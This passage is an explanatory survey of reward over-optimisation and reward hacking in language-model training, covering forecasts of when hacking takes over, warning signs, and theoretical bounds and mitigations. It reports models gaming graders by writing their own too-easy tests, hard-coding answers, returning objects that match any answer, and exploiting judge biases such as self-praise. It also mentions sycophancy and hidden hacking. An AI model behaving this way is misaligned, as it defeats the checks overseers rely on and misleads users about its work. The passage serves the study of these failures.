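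Without the first term, a calibrated model with a chance $q$ of being right earns $1 - q(1-q)$ on average. This is 0.79 at $q = 0.3$ but reaches its maximum of 1 at $q = 0$, so a model that struggles with a question can gain by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes results that fit this prediction. Training on a calibration score alone cut a model's accuracy from 31 per cent to under 1 per cent while almost eliminating its calibration error. Rewards that also counted correctness raised accuracy to between 63 and 72 per cent.

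### What a better score would count

Some leaderboards now count wrong answers and refusals separately. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, deducts one for each error and ignores refusals. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, at 79 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right), at 4 per cent.

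A model that knows almost nothing can get a low rate by refusing nearly every question. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came next at 8 per cent, and on an earlier version of the board Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1 per cent, to the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B.

A good score also has to include what users lose when a model declines to answer. In an invented example, model A gets 75 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 48 right and 2 wrong, and declines 50.

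| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | **75** | 48 |
| One point off per error | **60** | 46 |
| Three points off per error | 30 | **42** |
| Three points off per error, half a point off per refusal | **25** | 17 |

Model B is the better choice if errors do serious harm and people can easily find the answer elsewhere. If they can't, or if they turn to a less reliable source, model A may leave them better informed despite its extra mistakes. A benchmark can't show which model is better for every use, but its designers can report right answers, errors and refusals separately, and test the model with several stated penalties for wrong answers.

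Average accuracy also does not show how consistent a model is. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how reliably models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 per cent. A model with a 95 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt will get it right ten times in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. A user who asks once cannot know whether they have received a wrong answer.

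## Can the divergence be predicted?

OpenAI discovered only after releasing GPT-4o that it had become sycophantic. If developers could forecast when a proxy will diverge from what they want, they could stop optimising in time, collect more data or change how they train. Researchers have tried to forecast how much a given amount of optimisation will raise or lower the gold reward, and when reward hacking will become dominant in a training run. Nearly all of this work uses experiments in which the researchers already had a way to see what the proxy missed.

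### The over-optimisation curve

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They set the base policy's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations.

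Gold reward followed a simple curve when they plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the curve is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

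Gold reward peaks there, at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The peak is then at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | **0.80** |
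| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

A developer could measure gold reward for a few small values of N, work out $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and calculate where the peak is without optimising past it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve still fitted.

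Small measurement errors can shift the estimated peak considerably, though. In the example, the true gains are 0.51 with 4 candidates and 0.72 with 16. A developer who measured 0.75 instead of 0.72 would put the peak at about 1,100 candidates. Choosing from that many would give a true gain only 0.04 below the maximum, because the curve is so flat near the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was

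$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

which peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Errors matter more here because the peak depends exponentially on the ratio of the two coefficients. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, gold reward peaks at about 55 nats. If it is 2.7, the peak is at about 30.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly varied, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the researchers could predict the peak from the proxy's size. They think $\beta$ mostly reflects extremal failure, which would mean that larger proxies score unfamiliar answers better. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

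Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict how much retraining the reward model during RLHF would help. If the coefficients stay the same, splitting the process into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. Three rounds would then add 79 per cent as much as four. This fits the later experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which most of the improvement came in the first three of four rounds.

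### The same hump without a reward model

Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with one from the dataset, and the share of comparisons won by the model's summaries was used in place of gold reward.

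The win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Models with the loosest limits on divergence performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape they had found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

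Smaller models over-optimised sooner in these experiments, which seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result. A likely reason is that the language model also serves as the reward model in these methods, so making it smaller weakens the proxy. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer had almost no relation to its win rate. A developer couldn't have found the peak from the training statistics alone.

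### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of $K$, the largest gain they can achieve grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The mathematical model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It implies two upper limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies.

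The limit from divergence comes from the cost of moving a normal distribution. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average gain is zero. The cheapest way to raise the average reward by $g$ is to shift the whole bell curve up by $g$, which takes a KL divergence of $g^2/2\sigma^2$. With a budget of $K$, the gain therefore can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

This explains why gold reward rises with the square root of KL divergence at first, as Gao and colleagues observed.

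The limit from data comes from counting. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and they reveal nothing about any other answer. If a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to a given question, the developer has information about roughly $2pM$ relevant ones on average. Even if the data identified the best of these perfectly, the highest of $n$ normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The gain is therefore at most

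$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$$

Setting the two limits equal implies that the budget $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. A developer who collects 500 times as many comparisons can allow only about 6 more nats of divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new questions. They then recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any level of optimisation. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in this maximum. The fit remained good when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with an idealised version of reinforcement learning.

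Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. The fitted line doesn't have to pass through zero, so the gain needn't grow by exactly 1.4 times, but each further increase in data clearly adds less to it.

The exact form is less certain. Plain $\log M$ fitted just as well with the smallest proxy, although the square root did better with the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The researchers added data by increasing the number of questions from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each question, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of questions. The argument also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, so heavy tails could change it.

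The law also describes where the gains stop, but not how large the losses are beyond that point. In the mathematical model, a proxy that correctly estimates each answer's expected reward from the data never leads to a loss on average, however hard developers optimise it. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from errors in how real reward models estimate reward from the data.

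### Simulating a training run

Reward hacking can also spread quickly once a model finds a loophole and training keeps rewarding it. Developers can't always close loopholes in advance, and a model penalised for visible hacking may learn to hide it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) therefore tried to predict when hacking would take over under a given training plan. It defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks.

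One dataset contains 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million attempts. In most of the runs, the model was told that a function called `run_tests()` would check its program, but it couldn't see the function. It could earn the reward by writing its own version with tests that were too easy. In the other runs, the model could see a few example tests and store their answers in its program instead of solving the problem.

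SimHack is a small simulator that skips the language model altogether. For each problem, it tracks only the chances that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else:

1. It estimates the starting chances from attempts made before training.
2. It draws a random batch of simulated attempts, following the planned order of problems.
3. It updates the chances for every problem, using effects it learned from earlier real runs. Rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely.
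4. It repeats this to the end of the run, then starts again, and 100 simulated runs give a range of onset times.

Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator, SimHack, to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset of divergence in a model with 4 billion under eight new training plans. The error in the median onset was 11.3 per cent. Training the larger model five times under each plan and taking the median gave an error of 23.5 per cent, because onset varies so much between identical runs that five are a poor sample. SimHack also ranked the plans by risk more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the five runs.

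SimHack's advantage was much smaller for early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop in time. Its error for the earliest fifth of runs was 7.9 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the five real runs. By onset, half of the attempts are already hacks, so a careful developer would have to stop well before the predicted step.

A model's rate of hacking before training was a poor predictor of when hacking would take over. Hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, because it was more likely to find a loophole. It also took over sooner when the easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems, left for later, have few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

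Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to pick four promising orders for the training problems. In real runs, hacking took over, on average, 96.6 per cent later than with four ordinary orders, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before then. The comparison somewhat favours the new orders, because one of the ordinary orders put the problems most prone to hacking first and another put the easiest first. The new orders delayed hacking but did not close the loophole.

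The simulator can also identify individual problems that spread hacking to others. The top-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. The model's program returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Developers could repair or remove such problems before an expensive run, but the simulator works only for plans that use the same pool of problems as the earlier runs.

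### Knowing about a loophole before using it

A developer can also look for warning signs during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tested whether a model understands a flawed grader before it starts to exploit it. The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter coding model and tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compared as equal to any answer.

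At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs, which passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and how it got past the flawed tests. Two AI judges scored the answers. The PRIME score, named after the paper's initials, is the share of programs for which the model did well on all three questions.

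The abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and hacking became sustained, at a quarter of attempts, about 40 steps later. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could show. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time, those with low scores were hacking 5 per cent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 37 per cent for those with high scores.

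Reading the model's written reasoning would have given a weaker warning than direct questions, because about a third of the understanding of loopholes that the questions brought out was missing from the reasoning. The model described 82 per cent of the fixed set of hacks as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14 per cent at step 200. By then it identified most of them as failures, but was submitting hacks more often than ever.

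The PRIME score reflects what a model can do, but its behaviour still depends on the reward. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the full tests, its hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, but its score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high score therefore predicts hacking well only if the loophole is still open. A model that has stopped hacking may also start again quickly if a later stage of training uses a weak grader.

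The 40-step lead comes from averages over the training runs, and the researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. A developer would need to set a threshold in advance and test it on new tasks. The method also requires showing the model examples of known hacks, which aren't available for a loophole nobody has found.

### Which biases a model finds first

For open-ended tasks such as health advice, an AI judge usually scores answers against a written list of criteria, or *rubric*. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in such a judge to see how soon a model would find them. A second judge added half a point if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The first judge's score, without the bonus, stood in for true utility.

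A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on health questions and on following instructions. Hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of task and bias, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. These times were compared with an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

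| Task | Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. A plausible reason is that rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that come with them, so the model soon produces those features often enough to encounter the bonus. If this holds more widely, developers should expect early hacking of features that usually accompany good answers, such as citations or precise figures. But the pattern comes from only six runs, and nobody has used the ratio to predict when hacking will begin in new ones.

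A bias that takes hold late can still do serious damage. Self-praise took hold last in both tasks and did the most harm. On a separate test of health answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The researchers also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, while a monitor that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases. The agent finds the onset afterwards rather than predicting it, but it could still help developers decide which saved version of a model to go back to.

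### Which traits training favours

Each of these forecasts concerns a particular measure or loophole. A more general theory would predict which habits training will make more common. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they tested on several models and training set-ups. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait spread, which researchers have so far mostly discussed qualitatively.

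*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reward-seeking. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, perhaps because working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick that works on one task may earn nothing on the others. In the model, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking prevails even when it is very rare at first. Each tenfold fall in its initial frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

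The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during o3's training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat their test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. The two models differ in many ways, so the results don't show whether variety explains the difference, but they do suggest that a forecast may hold for one company's training run and fail for another's.

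### Forecasting false claims

No study has yet forecast when a model will start making false claims to its users. The over-optimisation curves come closest, but they predict gold reward, which can be an inaccurate measure of truth. Gao and colleagues' gold model learned from human preferences. If the raters missed a kind of error, the gold model probably misses it too, and gold reward could keep rising as answers became less accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

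SimHack avoids this problem because the full set of tests shows which programs work. To do the same for factual answers, researchers would need to check every attempt in the earlier runs. If they could check answers that easily, they might do better to reward accuracy directly. A forecast would be most useful where developers can carefully check answers from a few small runs but not from a large one.

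Wei and colleagues' courtroom game would be a good place to try this, because it has a fixed list of evidence and fabrication became much more common during training. But a warning sign like the PRIME score might fail there, because questioning a model would give little warning of falsehoods it now accepts as true. Wei and colleagues' later models accepted more of the same fabricated claims as true than earlier ones did, whereas Beigi and colleagues' model got better at recognising the same hacks as failures.

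It is also unclear how far these forecasts extend to the most capable models. Gao and colleagues expected their curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. SimHack's predictions carried over from a small model to a larger one, but both models used the same known loopholes. A much stronger model might find a loophole that the smaller model never tried, and the earlier runs would then provide no data for predicting it.

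## Can the divergence be bounded?

A forecast can fail if a new training run doesn't resemble the earlier ones. A bound would be safer, because it would limit how far true utility could fall even if the model found a loophole nobody had thought of. Several theorems show that no useful bound exists if optimisation is unlimited and the proxy has any errors. Others show that a bound can exist if optimisation is limited and the developers know certain facts about true utility.

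### Almost every proxy is hackable

In the cleaning-robot example, a proxy that counted only the attic and bedroom was safe, because no switch between cleaning plans could raise the proxy score and leave the owner worse off. Skalse and colleagues prove that this safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. If it switches to cleaning the whole house one day in six and doing nothing otherwise, its average proxy score rises to 0.33 while its average value to the owner falls to 0.5.

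The general argument is similar. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions gives policies of every value in between. For any other policy, one mixture matches its true utility and one matches its proxy score. If those mixtures differ, any mixture between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other. The only way to rule out such reversals is for the proxy to rank all policies exactly as true utility does. (A proxy that gives everything the same score also passes, but it is useless.)

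Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so the result applies to them. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy score, or only those that behave almost predictably, doesn't help.

A proxy can leave things out safely if there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Suppose a cleaning robot must follow a fixed plan, and the attic is worth 1 to its owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. A proxy that counts each room as 1 never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. A company choosing between four finished chatbots could therefore have a safe but imperfect measure. Training a chatbot is different because it adjusts probabilities continuously.

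A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### One wrong value

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* asks how accurate a proxy must be to rule out disaster. In its simplest model, the world has $|X|$ possible states, each worth between 0 and 1 to people. Developers can guarantee that the proxy gives the wrong value to at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if a strong enough optimiser pursuing it always ends up in the worst state.

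If people consider no state perfect (worth exactly 1), a catastrophic proxy can meet the guarantee whenever

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

This allows a single wrong value. Any stricter guarantee would require the proxy to have no errors at all. The paper's example is a railway junction where an AI system sets two switches as two trains approach:

| Setting | True utility | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
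| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but the system will choose the collision.

If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to overvalue the worst state and undervalue every perfect one. With 100 states, 20 of them perfect, that takes at least 21 errors. In a continuous world, however, no tolerance for error is strict enough to rule out catastrophe, because the proxy can match true utility almost everywhere and still have a spike at the worst state that is too thin for random sampling to find.

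These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. According to the paper, the proxy with the spike isn't particularly natural, and estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. As a rough illustration, suppose training replaces one of the four railway values, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The system chooses the collision only if the collision's value is the one replaced and the new number is above 0.9, which happens 2.5 per cent of the time. It causes an unnecessary delay 22.5 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the best choice.

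Random errors in a proxy utility function do more damage when there are more possible settings. Twenty railway switches have about a million. If the proxy gives random values to 1 per cent of these settings, about 10,000 values are wrong, and the highest of them will almost certainly exceed every correct value. The system will then choose more or less at random, which is better than deliberately choosing the worst setting but still unsafe.

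### The information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that pursuing an arbitrary goal competently is much more dangerous than acting at random. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would do everything it could to achieve it, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$, which lies between the results of acting at random and those of competently pursuing a random goal.

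They then ask how much information about true utility a proxy must contain to keep a highly capable system above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

The baseline $b$ is the average true utility of pursuing the best goal chosen without any information, plus half a standard deviation. The *attainability* $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If outcomes differ, $p$ is the highest such chance. If a designer describes only one safe outcome, the system probably can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes to make it likely that the system can reach at least one.

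Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The expression in brackets is then about 2.33, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is just under 300 kilobytes and usually less than a phone photograph takes up. If people supply the information by comparing pairs of outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is nearly eight times the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, but a large company could afford to collect that many.

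Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive, because it could take terabytes to specify one outcome and a system might need millions or billions of them. This conclusion needs a far smaller baseline than 0.01:

| Baseline | Minimum if attainability is one in a million | Minimum if attainability is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 megabytes | 0.29 gigabytes |
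| One in a billion | 1.7 megabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |
| $10^{-100}$ | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |

For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It could be that small if almost every possible future is worthless. But the length of an outcome's full description doesn't tell us whether it is, because a short message can identify a safe outcome if safe outcomes are fairly common. The figures in the table are minimums, so they don't show that 300 kilobytes would be enough in any real case.

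The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so telling the system that a blackout in Leeds is bad would tell it nothing about a blackout in York. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells in which every outcome has the same value. They argue that this barely reduces the requirement, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

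The minimum depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, the system can reach at least one outcome in a given cell 63 per cent of the time. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. The true figure presumably lies between these extremes, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

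Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. However little information the designers can convey, some proxy, optimised with some level of pressure, does better than acting without information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. But the result doesn't establish which proxy to use or how much pressure is safe.

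### Picking at random from the top

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation by choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of what the base policy would do. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it. For example, a 10 per cent quantiliser ranks possible answers by proxy score and samples from the top tenth, weighting each answer by its probability under the base policy.

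The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ can make an answer at most $1/q$ times more likely than before:

$$Q(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}$$

Here $Q$ is the quantiliser and $\pi_0$ is the base policy. If answer $y$ does harm $h(y)$, which is never negative, multiplying both sides by $h(y)$ and adding up all the answers gives

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,h(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,h(y)$$

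If one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers contains a dangerous falsehood, sampling from the 10 per cent that score highest on the proxy raises the rate to at most one in 1,000, and sampling from the top 1 per cent raises it to at most one in 100. This limit holds however inaccurate the proxy's scores are, and the developers don't need to know which answers are dangerous.

Best-of-N has a similar limit. An answer can't be chosen unless it is among the N candidates, so choosing the best of ten raises any answer's probability at most tenfold. But a quantiliser gets a higher proxy score under the same limit. Sampling from the top tenth gives an answer at the 95th percentile on average, while the best of ten is at about the 91st. MIRI notes that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with this limit on harm.

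The three-answer example from the first section shows how the choice of $q$ matters. Its rare bad answer has the highest proxy score, so it is always in the top fraction:

| Fraction sampled | Chance of the bad answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

The top half does better than best-of-N at its peak, which was 0.844. The top 5 per cent does worse than the base policy.

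The guarantee covers a single choice. If a chatbot picks from the top half at each turn of an eight-turn conversation, the limit on harm rises from twice the base policy's level to 256 times that level. Picking from the top half of complete conversations would keep the limit at twice the base level, but a chatbot can't generate the user's replies in advance. MIRI says that quantilisers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

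Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simple games, using human demonstrations as the base policy. In one, a virtual robot got its proxy reward for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three games. However, only the strictest quantiliser, which used the top 1 per cent, did clearly better than imitating the demonstrations, and only in the leaning game. In the other two, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

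The theory didn't predict this pattern. Carey shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Pinball was the only game that met this condition, but quantilisation gave no benefit there. The tested systems had only a sample of demonstrations and learned to imitate the best of them imperfectly, so they weren't exact quantilisers.

### Stopping before the proxy turns

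Developers can also optimise normally and stop early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues give a rule for when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which they call its *occupancy measure*. Each policy is then a point in a space, and the proxy and true utility are directions in that space.

If the angle between the directions of proxy reward and true utility is less than 90 degrees, moving straight towards higher proxy reward also raises true utility. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible and has to turn and follow it. Proxy reward can still rise there, but true utility may fall.

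Suppose the developers know that the proxy and true utility are at most $\theta$ apart. If the policy is moving at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy, then in the worst case it is moving at $\phi + \theta$ to true utility. It is safe to continue while this total is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

$$\cos\phi > \sin\theta$$

The left-hand side is the current gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, as a share of the largest possible gain. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training should stop when this share falls to 50 per cent. If $\theta$ is 10 degrees, training can continue until it falls to 17 per cent.

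Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds of at most 512 states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without early stopping, but never fell with it. However, the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world, because it stops as soon as any possible version of true utility might start to fall. In most of these experiments true reward would not have fallen anyway, so the rule is best suited to cases where a decline would be very harmful. If the developers underestimate $\theta$, the rule may not prevent a fall.

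### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation $r$ between the proxy and true utility under the base policy. Let $P$ be the gain in proxy score and $G$ the gain in true utility, both measured in the base policy's standard deviations. Then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, is another measure of distance from the base policy. To calculate it for a chatbot, we work out how many times more likely each answer has become, average this over the optimised policy's answers, and subtract 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm instead. An answer that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 999 towards the chi-squared average but only 6.9 towards KL divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalises answers that the base policy would almost never give much more heavily. It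 also works with heavy-tailed scores, where a KL limit can fail, as long as the scores have finite variance.

In the three-answer example, where the correlation is 0.88, the theorem guarantees an average acceptability of at least 0.83 for the top half of answers, and the actual figure is 0.88. For the top 2 per cent, it guarantees only 0.37, and the actual figure is 0.40. The bound is therefore close to the actual average in both cases.

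Stronger selection needs a better proxy. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the theorem guarantees an improvement from sampling the top half only when the correlation is above 0.60. For the top 10 per cent it must be above 0.81, and for the top 1 per cent above 0.96.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings. For tasks with many steps, they applied it to the occupancy measure, because a small change in each action can eventually lead to very different situations. In a diabetes simulator, for instance, giving slightly less insulin each time took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) for each penalty at the strength that worked best.

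| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

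Training without a penalty made every system much worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy improved on the base policy in every setting, and clearly beat the usual KL penalty for glucose control and the tomato game. The evidence for chatbots is weak, because the advantage over KL was only 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across training runs. Choosing the best strength for each penalty required measurements of true reward, which developers usually don't have.

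*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. A proxy with this kind of guarantee may still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition.

### Scoring pessimistically

Another approach is to distrust high scores unless several reward models agree on them. Developers train a group of models, called an *ensemble*, and use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose five models give a polished fabrication 9, 9, 8, 9 and 3, and a plain correct answer 7, 7, 6, 7 and 7. Averaging the scores would favour the fabrication, but using the lowest score favours the correct answer by 6 to 3.

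Using the lowest score in the ensemble would give a guarantee if, for every answer, at least one model did not overrate it. The lowest score would then never exceed true utility, so an answer with a lowest score of 6 would be worth at least 6. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, since all five models may learn from raters who missed the same error. If the fifth model had also given the fabrication a 9, the lowest score would have been 8 and the fabrication would have been chosen.

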